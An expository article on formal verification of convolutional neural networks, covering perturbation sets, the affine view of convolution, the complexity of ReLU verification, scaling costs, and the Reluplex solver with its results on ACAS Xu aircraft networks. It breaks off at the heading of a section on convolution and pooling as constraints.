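# Reachability analysis for verifying convolutional neural networks

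## Convolutional networks and the question a verifier answers

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images and other grid-shaped data. It passes an image, represented as a grid of numbers, through a series of layers, many of which slide a small window of weights across the grid and combine the numbers under the window. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a large collection of examples. The trained network can be very accurate on average and still misclassify an image that differs only slightly from one it classifies correctly.

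Neural network verification means trying to prove that no such failure exists for a given network and a given set of inputs. The goal comes from program verification, where a proof shows that a program computes exactly what its specification requires. Image recognition has no such specification, because nobody can define mathematically what makes something a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, concludes that verifiers have to check narrower properties, and that researchers have studied robustness the most.

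### One image and its neighbours

Take a greyscale image of a handwritten 7, 28 by 28 pixels, which a network classifies correctly. Call it x₀. Now let every pixel vary by up to ε in either direction. The images that result, infinitely many of them, make up the perturbation set X, the set of inputs over which the property must hold:

X = {x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i}

The network's output is a list of ten scores, one for each digit, and the highest score names the class. The network is robust on X if every image in X receives the same, correct class, here 7. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put this and every other verification question into one form. Writing f for the function that the network computes and Y for the set of permitted outputs, the claim to prove is

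if x ∈ X, then f(x) ∈ Y.

For robustness, Y contains the outputs in which the score for 7 exceeds each of the other nine. An image in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim. (Many classifiers end with a further function, softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It does not change which score is highest, so a verifier can leave it out.)

Testing cannot establish robustness because there are too many perturbed images to check. Even if each of the 784 pixels could only stay the same, rise by one grey level or fall by one, there would be 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. The real perturbation set is a continuum, so it contains infinitely many.

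The perturbation set need not be a box around an image. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) uses two different kinds. For handwritten digits, only the brightest pixels vary, about 15 per image in one setting, and each can take any value between 0 and a small fraction of its original brightness. For photographs, the paper takes an image and a doctored copy that fools the network, and varies only how much of the doctoring is applied. A claim that a network "is robust" therefore means very little without a description of the perturbation set.

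### What the layers compute

A network with n layers computes L₁, then L₂ on the result, and so on up to Lₙ. What matters most about a layer, for the purposes of a proof, is whether it is affine, that is, whether it multiplies its input by a fixed matrix W and adds a fixed vector b:

z = Wx + b

A fully connected layer has an independent weight for every pair of input and output. Older verification methods were designed for such layers, usually with a simple nonlinear function after each.

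A convolution layer has a filter, which is a small grid of weights, say 2 by 2. The layer places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds the products and a constant, the bias, to get one output number. It then moves the filter by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeats the calculation with the same weights until the filter has covered the image. If the image has several channels, such as the three in a colour image, the filter has a grid of weights for each channel, and the layer adds the products from all of them. Most layers apply many filters, each with its own bias, and each filter produces one channel of the output.

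A filter wider than one pixel makes the output smaller than the input. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5 by 5 filters shrink a 240 by 240 image to 200 by 200, removing 30% of its area. Padding, a border of extra pixels (usually zeros) around the input, prevents this. For an n by n image, a k by k filter, padding p and stride s, each side of the output has ⌊(n + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1 entries, where the brackets mean rounding down.

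Convolution is affine, even though it slides a filter across the image. *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution* (2024) constructs the matrix explicitly. For example, a 2 by 2 filter with stride 2 and no padding produces four outputs from a 4 by 4 image. If the image is written as a column of 16 numbers, the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the filter's four weights, in the columns of the four pixels under the filter at that position, and zeros everywhere else. The same four weights appear in every row, which is what "shared weights" means. A fully connected layer of the same shape would have 64 weights, all free to differ.

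Two other common layers are affine too. Average pooling replaces each small patch of values by its mean, so it is a convolution with equal weights, applied to each channel separately. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ from each channel and divides by √(σ² + c), where σ² is a variance and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies by one learned number and adds another. During training μ and σ² change from batch to batch, but verification takes place after training, when they and the learned numbers are fixed, so the layer only scales and shifts each channel.

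The remaining two layer types are ReLU and max pooling. ReLU, the activation function max(0, x), keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Max pooling replaces each small patch of values with its largest value. Both layers are piecewise linear but not affine. Their input space divides into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the layer acts as an affine map. A ReLU neuron has two regions, active (the input passes through) and inactive (the output is zero). If its input is negative for some images in the perturbation set and positive for others, the neuron is unstable, and no single affine map describes it over the whole set.

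Max pooling adds no new kind of function, since, as Liu and colleagues note, a maximum of two numbers is a ReLU in disguise:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

Three such steps give the maximum of a 2 by 2 patch. Results about ReLU networks therefore also cover networks with max pooling, though treating pooling this way may not be wise.

A composition of affine maps is affine, so a network with only affine layers can be reduced to one matrix and one vector, however deep it is. Checking its robustness over a box would only require solving a few linear programs. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and computers can solve even large ones efficiently. Verification is difficult because ReLU and max pooling are not affine.

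### A running example

Later sections come back to one small case, adapted from an example by Tran and colleagues. A 2 by 2 patch of an image has the rows

(0, 4 + a)
(2, 5)

where a can take any value in [−2, 2]. Three pixels stay as they are and the top right one varies between 2 and 6. The filter has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and the bias is −1. Convolution gives

1·0 + 1·(4 + a) − 1·2 + 0·5 − 1 = 1 + a,

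which lies in [−1, 3]. Max pooling of the same patch gives max(4 + a, 5), because the entries 0 and 2 can never exceed 5.

The reachable set of a layer or a whole network is the set of all outputs it can produce from a given set of inputs. For the convolution here, it is the interval [−1, 3], which takes one line to find. Finding it for a deep network may take far too much computation, and many verifiers compute something else instead.

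Suppose the property to prove is that the convolution's output stays below 3.5, and a quick method returns the interval [−2, 4] instead of [−1, 3]. This interval is an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly outputs that cannot occur. It proves that the output stays below 5, but not that it stays below 3.5, because it contains values above 3.5. No permitted a produces those values, but the method cannot detect this, so it should return "unknown".

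An under-approximation, by contrast, contains only outputs that do occur, but perhaps not all of them. Trying a = −2, 0 and 2 yields the outputs −1, 1 and 3. This refutes the claim that the output stays below 2, with a = 2 as the counterexample, but it cannot prove the claim about 3.5, because an untried value of a might violate it. Ordinary testing is under-approximation in this sense. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the exact solver of that name, describes a less obvious use. If a ReLU's input can fall only very slightly below zero, the solver can ignore the negative values and treat the ReLU as active. Any counterexample it then finds is genuine, but it may miss counterexamples that involve the values it ignored.

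A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always produces a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier that relies only on over-approximation is sound but incomplete.

### Two ways to ask

A verifier can check the property by searching for a counterexample. It writes down the constraints that define X, the equations of every layer, and the condition that the output lies outside Y, then passes them to a solver, which determines whether any assignment of numbers satisfies them all. This does not require computing the reachable set. If the solver returns "satisfiable", its assignment contains a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists, so the property holds. For the handwritten 7, "outside Y" means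 that at least one of the nine other scores is at least as high as the score for 7, and the verifier can run nine queries, one for each rival digit. Most tools now read such queries in a common format, VNN-LIB, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes as part of the infrastructure of the field's annual competition.

The other way is to compute the outputs first and look at them afterwards. Set propagation starts from X, computes the set of all values that the first layer can produce, takes that set as the input to the second layer, and continues to the end:

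R₁ = L₁(X), R₂ = L₂(R₁), …, Rₙ = Lₙ(Rₙ₋₁)

The verifier then checks whether Rₙ lies inside Y. If X is a polytope (a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities), the exact Rₙ for a ReLU network is a union of polytopes, and *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that the final check takes several linear programs. A verifier can instead propagate an enclosure of the exact set through the layers, which gives an over-approximation of Rₙ.

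In the running example, the first approach searches for an a in [−2, 2] with 1 + a ≥ 3.5 and finds none. The second computes the range of 1 + a, which is [−1, 3], and checks that its upper bound is less than 3.5.

Whether a verifier solves constraints or propagates sets is independent of whether it is exact. Set propagation is complete when the sets are exact, and a solver that replaces each ReLU with a looser constraint is no longer exact, although it still searches for a failure. Albarghouthi's textbook covers constraint-based methods in one part, under the heading of complete verification, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate, in another. This layout can give the impression that solving is always exact and propagation always approximate.

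### Why the worst case is bad

The solver must decide whether any input satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all of them, but nobody has found such an algorithm.

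The proof turns a classic NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause holds. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not r" as 1 − r. For a clause whose three parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ it computes

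1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses. If there are m of them, its output can reach m exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier would be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

There is a catch, which is that network inputs are real numbers and can lie between 0 and 1. Set every input to ½. The parts of each clause then sum to 3/2, each clause gets the value 1, and the output reaches m even if the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues saw the problem and added a piece of network to each input x that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, with the requirement that the result lie between 0 and ε. But at x = ½ both terms are zero, and zero is allowed, so the offending point survives. (Requiring the result to equal ε would have excluded everything except 0 and 1.)

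In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) criticised this step, which Katz and colleagues had already fixed in a follow-up article, and found a gap in the other half of the proof. The original proof used the violating input as the short certificate without showing that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list that states whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Once these states are fixed, every layer is affine, and a linear program can check whether a violating input exists. The theorem therefore still holds. The repaired proof also covers every piecewise linear activation function and shows that a network with a bounded number of ReLUs can be verified in polynomial time, however many affine nodes it has. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as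 anything in NP, even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Convolutional networks can be as hard to verify as fully connected ones, because a fully connected layer is a convolution with one filter per output, each as large as the input.

Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. The complementary problem, proving that all outputs stay within a given range, is co-NP-complete (Wurm, 2026, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*). Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a proof of robustness may be enormous, and most complexity theorists expect that some true robustness claims have no short proof.

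The running time of every known complete verifier therefore grows exponentially in the worst case. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, and a naive solver may have to try every one. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. They still proved several properties of these networks, because many of the combinations did not have to be checked separately.

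Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that it is NP-hard even to approximate the largest output of a ReLU network to within any constant factor. Enclosures can be computed quickly, but unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast method can guarantee a reasonably tight enclosure for every network.

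Exact verification can be hard even for networks whose weights are not finely tuned. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks chosen by an adversary, with random noise then added to every weight and bias. With weights between −1 and 1 and a noise level of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. Because the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, Soltanalian does not claim that the networks people train are usually hard to verify. Theorems of this kind leave that question open, and answering it requires running verifiers on trained networks.

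## What makes convolutional networks hard to verify

Convolution is affine, and verifiers handle affine layers exactly. In principle, any method for fully connected layers therefore also covers convolution, once the layer is written out as a matrix. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that existing tools can verify convolutional networks, but typically only by reducing them to the fully connected case. Convolutional networks are still hard to verify, partly because the matrix wastes a great deal of memory and time, and partly because of the number of neurons and pixels and the layers that surround the convolutions.

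### Writing a convolution as a matrix

Suppose the first layer of a network applies 32 filters of size 3 by 3 to a 28 by 28 greyscale image, with stride 1 and no padding. Each filter has 9 weights, which makes 288 for the layer, leaving aside the biases. Each filter fits on the image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so the layer has 32 × 676 = 21,632 outputs. Its matrix needs one row per output and one column per pixel:

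21,632 × 784 = 16,959,488 entries

Each output depends on 9 pixels, so each row of the matrix has at most 9 non-zero entries. The whole matrix therefore has at most 21,632 × 9 = 194,688 non-zero entries, about 1.1% of the total. These entries are the 288 filter weights, each repeated 676 times. At four bytes per number, the filters take up about 1 kilobyte, while the dense matrix takes up 68 megabytes.

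Deeper layers are harder to verify because they have many input channels. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) considers a layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values. The layer's matrix can have 65,536 rows and as many columns, and take up 17 gigabytes. The paper's verifier multiplies matrices under a cryptographic protocol that treats every matrix as dense, and the projected communication for the whole network is in the terabytes.

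Ordinary verifiers don't have this traffic, but they do run out of memory. The most successful ones use graphics processors, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* points out that the weight matrices and the coefficients of the bounds must fit on a single device. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) used a 16-gigabyte processor, which was too small to hold even the ResNet-18 matrix. They report that standard matrix multiplication ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons, although most of the multiplications were by zero.

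The time a tool loses by converting convolutional layers to dense matrices depends on the depth of the network. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) compared a bounding method that keeps layers in convolutional form with an older one that converts them. On five networks of four to seven layers, the convolutional method was 3.4 to 10.5 times as fast. It was 1.4 to 5.2 times as fast as a version of the older method with sparse matrices, which skips the zeros but ignores the shared weights. For a network with an r by r input and m layers of n filters, each k by k, the paper gives running times of r²m⁶k⁴n³ for the convolutional method and r⁶m²n³ for the dense one, up to constant factors. The dense method therefore takes (r/(mk))⁴ times as long, which is about 30 for four layers and less than 1 for ten when r = 28 and k = 3.

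The exact crossover means little, since the formulas omit the constants, but the trend arises because each convolution widens the block of pixels a neuron can depend on. An output of a 3 by 3 convolution depends on a 3 by 3 block of the layer's input. After two such layers, an output depends on a 5 by 5 block of the image, and after fourteen, the block is wider than the image. A neuron that deep can depend on nearly every pixel, so a verifier that expresses it in terms of the pixels has few zero coefficients to skip.

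Developers also have to add support for each type of layer separately. Transposed convolution, which usually turns a small grid into a larger one, is affine like ordinary convolution, but according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), none of the main bound-propagation tools natively supports it.

A constraint solver receives the example layer as 21,632 separate equations. Ostrovsky and colleagues warn that this translation alone may greatly increase the number of constraints. Weight sharing does not reduce the number of equations, because each output is a different function of the image. A tool that spent no computation on zeros would still have to handle 21,632 outputs, and in most networks each one feeds a ReLU.

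### More neurons and more pixels

Convolutional networks can have far more neurons than fully connected ones. Among the six-layer networks that Müller and colleagues tested on handwritten digits, a fully connected one had 3,010 neurons, while the convolutional ones had between 48,000 and 176,000. Their largest network, a classifier for small colour photographs, had 34 layers and 967,000 neurons.

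A network with more neurons can have more unstable ones, and each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases to check. If only 1% of the 21,632 ReLUs in the example were unstable, there would be up to 2²¹⁶ cases, or about 10⁶⁵. Proving neurons stable reduces this maximum just as quickly, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes. If tighter bounds show that ten more neurons are stable, the maximum falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

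The total number of neurons is nevertheless a poor guide to difficulty. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines fast bounds with a search through cases, on a fully connected digit-recognition network with 500 ReLUs. With a limit of 2,000 seconds per image, it left half of the images undecided. On a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, it decided every image, taking two seconds per image. The comparison is uneven because the larger network was trained to be easy to verify, which left it with an accuracy of 29%.

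Two of Müller and colleagues' digit-classification networks allow a fairer comparison, because both had ordinary training and were tested with the same perturbation, 8 grey levels out of 255 in every pixel. The verifier proved robustness for 74% of the correctly classified images on the fully connected network, which had 3,010 neurons, and for 90% on the convolutional network, which had 88,000. A large network may have few unstable neurons on a given perturbation set, depending on its training and the size of the perturbation.

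Images are also large inputs. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified take five numbers, so a verifier can cut the input range into smaller boxes and check them one at a time. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes for these networks, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 28 by 28 image, which is too many to check this way.

Methods that propagate sets have a different problem with large inputs, which is memory use. Tran and colleagues describe a set of images as an ImageStar, an anchor image plus a weighted sum of generator images, with linear constraints on the weights. Convolving an ImageStar is exact and simple, since the verifier convolves the anchor and each generator separately. But if every value in a 224 by 224 colour image can vary independently, the set needs 150,528 generators. After a layer with 64 filters that preserves the image size, storing them in full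 at eight bytes per number would take 3.9 terabytes. Tran and colleagues estimate that even 100 generators of this size need about 2.4 gigabytes.

### Max pooling

A ReLU has two cases, but a max pooling window has one for each value that could be the largest. In the running example, pooling gives max(4 + a, 5), which is 5 when a is below 1 and 4 + a when a is above 1. These are two affine maps, and there could be four if all four pixels varied. A 2 by 2 pooling layer after the example convolution has 13 × 13 × 32 = 5,408 windows, and an exact method may have to split its set at any of them.

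Rewriting max pooling with ReLUs creates unnecessary cases. The three ReLUs for a 2 by 2 window have 2³ = 8 combinations of states, although only four values can be the maximum. The extra combinations arise because the ReLUs also compare the two values in the pair that doesn't contain the maximum, which has no effect on the output.

Approximate methods do not split at the pooling windows, but pooling loosens their bounds. Boopathy and colleagues tested a digit network modelled on LeNet, an early convolutional network, with and without its pooling layers. The largest change per pixel for which they could prove robustness averaged 0.0120 with pooling and 0.0273 without. Attacks, which search for counterexamples, needed a larger average change to fool the network with pooling (0.1705) than the one without (0.1240). These averages come from only ten images, and an attack can miss smaller changes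 that would have worked. Still, pooling seems to have made the network harder to prove robust without making it less robust.

Later work also suggests that the early bounds for pooling were much looser than necessary. In *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) derived the tightest linear bounds for individual pooling neurons. On networks with max pooling, they certified perturbations up to 254% larger than earlier tools could. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) reports a gain of up to 111% from a different approximation of max pooling.

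### Depth and branches

When a verifier over-approximates one layer, the next layer starts from a set that is already too large. In an example simplified from Liao and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each result lies in [−2, 2], and in [0, 2] after a ReLU. A neuron in the next layer adds the two. A method that stores only an interval for each neuron computes the interval [0, 4] for the sum. But the first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1, so they cannot both be 2. The sum in fact never exceeds 2, so the interval is twice as wide as it should be. The extra width may make a later ReLU appear unstable when it is not, which loosens the bounds again.

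Convolution creates such dependencies throughout a layer. With stride 1, neighbouring positions of a 3 by 3 filter share six of their nine pixels, and all 32 filters of the example layer use the same nine pixels at each position.

How much depth weakens a method depends on how many of these dependencies it keeps. Tran and colleagues compared an approximate version of their ImageStar method with their own implementation of a polytope method, which bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons. In one setting with 100 digit images, the polytope method proved robustness for 65 images on a small network but only 38 on a medium-sized one, while the ImageStar method proved it for 71 and 88. Since the ImageStar method did better on the larger network, the polytope method's decline must come from its bounds and not from a less robust network.

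Residual connections cause a different problem. In a residual block, the input passes through one or more layers, and the network then adds the original input to the result. In a simple chain of layers, a verifier needs only the set from the previous layer. In a residual block, it must also keep the earlier set until the two branches meet, and keep track of the fact that both started from the same values. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], one branch passes x along unchanged and the other computes −x/2. The sum is x/2, which lies in [−½, ½]. Adding the two branches' intervals instead gives [−1½, 1½], which is three times too wide. Müller and colleagues avoid this by tracing the bounds backwards through each branch separately and adding the coefficients at the point where the branches split. In this example, the verifier simplifies x − x/2 to x/2 before substituting the bounds on x.

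### Where the time goes

To determine whether a ReLU is unstable, or which pixels can win a pooling window, a verifier needs to know the range of each value. Finding an exact range over an ImageStar takes two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. Tran and colleagues estimated the cost for an array of 224 by 224 by 32 values, assuming that each linear program takes 0.01 seconds:

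224 × 224 × 32 = 1,605,632 values

1,605,632 × 2 × 0.01 seconds ≈ 32,100 seconds ≈ 8.9 hours

The reported total is "about 10 hours". The paper counts only one program per value, which would take 4.5 hours, so the total presumably assumes two. The 10 hours cover only one set at one layer, and an exact method may have many sets to process by that layer.

Their verifier avoids most of this work by first computing rough ranges from the limits on the generators' weights, without solving any linear programs. These ranges are wider than the true ones, but they are narrow enough to show that most ReLUs are stable and that most pixels cannot be the maximum in their pooling window. The verifier then solves linear programs only for the remaining cases.

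Linear programs took up most of the time when Tran and colleagues verified VGG19, a 19-layer classifier for photographs. They applied half of a known attack to an image of a bell pepper and let the strength of the attack vary by a tiny amount. Verification took 72 seconds with the approximate method and 234 seconds with the exact one. The 18 ReLU layers and 5 max pooling layers took most of the time, while the convolution and fully connected layers took little. When VGG19 classifies an image, by contrast, the convolutions do almost all of the arithmetic. However, the perturbation set in this test started with only one generator, which made convolution about as fast as it can be. With a larger perturbation set, every type of layer would have taken longer.

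## Reluplex and its extension to convolution, Conv-Reluplex

A naive exact solver tries every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids trying most of them. During its search, it lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, and it splits the ReLU into its two states only if repeated attempts to fix the violation fail. The name stands for "ReLU with Simplex", because the algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs.

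### The case for a definite answer

Katz and colleagues had an aircraft collision-avoidance system in mind. Earlier certification work on that system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they argue that even so many tests cannot rule out faulty behaviour in a neural network.

They raise a similar objection to a verification method of the time that replaced the neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points, because its proofs hold only if those points represent the neighbourhood correctly. Another method considered neighbourhoods so small that every ReLU stayed in one state. This reduces the problem to a linear program, but it is unclear how to handle an input that puts a ReLU exactly on the boundary between its states. Reluplex requires neither a finite set of points nor such small neighbourhoods.

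A complete solver is also useful when the property fails, because it returns a counterexample that engineers can add to the training data. If a verifier returns "unknown" instead, the user cannot tell whether the network is unsafe or the approximation was too loose.

Because Reluplex gives definite answers, it can also measure the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used it this way in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. An attack first supplies an adversarial example, whose distance from the original image is an upper limit on the smallest change. The lower limit starts at zero. Each query to the solver either finds a closer example, which reduces the upper limit, or proves that none exists within some distance, which raises the lower limit. Attacks alone can only reduce the upper limit. The procedure ends when the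 two limits are as close as the user requires.

### Equations, bounds and ReLU pairs

Reluplex gives every ReLU neuron two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. The weights and biases become linear equations that connect the f variables of one layer to the b variables of the next. The solver keeps a separate list of the pairs (b, f), which must each satisfy f = max(0, b). Every variable also has a lower and an upper bound, possibly infinite. The perturbation set bounds the inputs, and the negation of the property bounds the outputs.

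The solver keeps one value for each variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may violate some of the bounds. To keep the equations true, the solver expresses one dependent (basic) variable in each equation in terms of free (non-basic) variables. It can change a free variable directly and recalculate the dependent ones.

If a dependent variable is out of bounds, the solver pivots, rearranging the equation so that the variable swaps places with a free one. The free variable must be able to move, within its own bounds, in the direction that brings the dependent variable back toward its bounds. If no free variable can, the bounds contradict the equations and there is no solution.

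So far this is the ordinary simplex method. Reluplex adds a step for the pairs. Once all variables are within their bounds, it looks for a pair with f ≠ max(0, b) and repairs it by changing either b or f, pivoting first if necessary. If the repair pushes other variables out of bounds, the solver corrects those before it returns to the pairs. It has found a solution when all variables are within their bounds and every pair satisfies f = max(0, b).

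In the running example, the convolution gives b = 1 + a, with a in [−2, 2], and the ReLU gives f = max(0, b). Suppose we want to prove that f stays below 2.5. The query is then f ≥ 2.5. All variables start at zero, so the constant in the equation needs its own variable, c, which is defined as b − a and has both bounds set to 1. At the start, c is the dependent variable.

| Step | a | b | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
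| Start from zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise f to its lower bound | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Swap c with a, then set c to 1 | −1 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Repair the pair by setting b to 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

After the swap, the equation is a = b − c, so a changes in the last two rows. In the last row, every bound holds and f equals max(0, b), so the query is satisfiable and a = 1.5 is the counterexample. The ReLU is unstable because b can lie anywhere in [−1, 3], but the solver never had to split on it.

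### Tightening bounds and splitting cases

If the property is instead "f stays below 3.5", which is true, the search for f ≥ 3.5 would loop forever using only the steps above. Repairing the pair sets b to 3.5 and therefore a to 2.5, which is out of bounds. Moving a back to 2 reduces b to 3, which breaks the pair again.

Reluplex can settle this query by tightening bounds. If a dependent variable y equals a sum of terms wⱼxⱼ, then

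upper bound of y = Σ (wⱼ × upper bound of xⱼ, if wⱼ > 0) + Σ (wⱼ × lower bound of xⱼ, if wⱼ < 0),

and the lower bound follows in the same way with the roles reversed. From b = a + c the solver obtains b ≤ 2 + 1 = 3. Since f must be at least 3.5, which is positive, the ReLU can only be active, so f = b and b ≥ 3.5. The two bounds on b contradict each other, and the query is unsatisfiable.

The solver has to split on the state of a ReLU when bounds alone cannot settle a query. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), which equals |a|, and the query is whether the output can reach 2.5 when a lies in [−2, 2]. Each ReLU is at most 2, so the bound on the sum is 4, which does not rule out 2.5. If a ≥ 0, the second ReLU is zero, and if a ≤ 0, the first is zero, so the sum is at most 2 in both cases and cannot reach 2.5. One split is enough for the two unstable ReLUs because choosing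 the state of the first also determines the second.

Katz and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale. After a split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often fixed all the others. Their implementation splits on a pair only after five attempts to repair it, a number they chose by experiment. It also analyses contradictions to see which split caused them. If a contradiction found after eight nested splits follows from the fifth, the implementation can undo the last three without trying their other cases.

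Reluplex is sound because no step discards a solution. Pivots rewrite the equations without changing which values satisfy them, bound tightening removes only impossible values, and the two cases of a split together cover every possibility. Reluplex is also complete because, in the worst case, it can split on every ReLU, leaving only linear problems. Simplex always terminates on these if it chooses its pivots by a suitable rule.

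These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the implementation uses floating point because a query on a large network can take millions of pivots, and exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the equations from the original ones if it exceeded 10⁻⁶, which happened at most twice in most experiments. They acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness. Running the network will expose a false counterexample, but an "unsatisfiable" result cannot be tested this way. Katz and colleagues left to future work the generation of proofs that a separate program could verify.

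### The aircraft networks

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft is near. Its first version used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes a distance, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network is fully connected, with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

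On two of the networks, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, an optimisation program, and with four SMT solvers, general-purpose tools that combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. They posed eight queries, each asking whether an output could reach a certain value, with a limit of four hours. Reluplex solved seven in under ten seconds each and the eighth in 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three in about a second each, but ran out of time on every query that needed case splits. Two of the SMT solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measures how quickly the tools find a solution, but not how well they prove that none exists.

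The main experiment did include proofs. It covered ten properties, some of which apply to nearly all the networks and some to only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
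| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead and slower: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in one region each | 4 | all proved | 89 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. As 7, after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 cases in about ten days of computing time. For property 1, it made about 37,000 splits per proved network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Property 7, which timed out, allowed the intruder to be at any angle and any distance up to 60,760 feet. Property 3, which took 11 minutes per network on average, covered only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles.

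The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy, already seen in simulations, between the network and the lookup table. Katz and colleagues report that retraining will address it. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were genuine, but the behaviour was acceptable because the property was stricter than the system needed. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear" can be the worst option even when the intruder is far away.

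Katz and colleagues also tested one network's robustness at five inputs, letting every component of each input vary by up to δ. The results for three of these inputs follow.

| δ | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | proved, 57 s | proved, 1 s | proved, 6 s |
| 0.025 | proved, 609 s | proved, 53 s | proved, 221 s |
| 0.05 | refuted, 24 s | proved, 99 s | proved, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | refuted, 239 s | proved, 436 s | proved, 4,344 s |
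| 0.1 | refuted, 135 s | proved, 863 s | proved, 14,560 s |

At point 5, on the same network with only five inputs, a perturbation ten times as large took about 2,400 times as long to prove safe. A stronger property, global robustness, requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs. Checking it requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

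### Convolution and pooling as constraints

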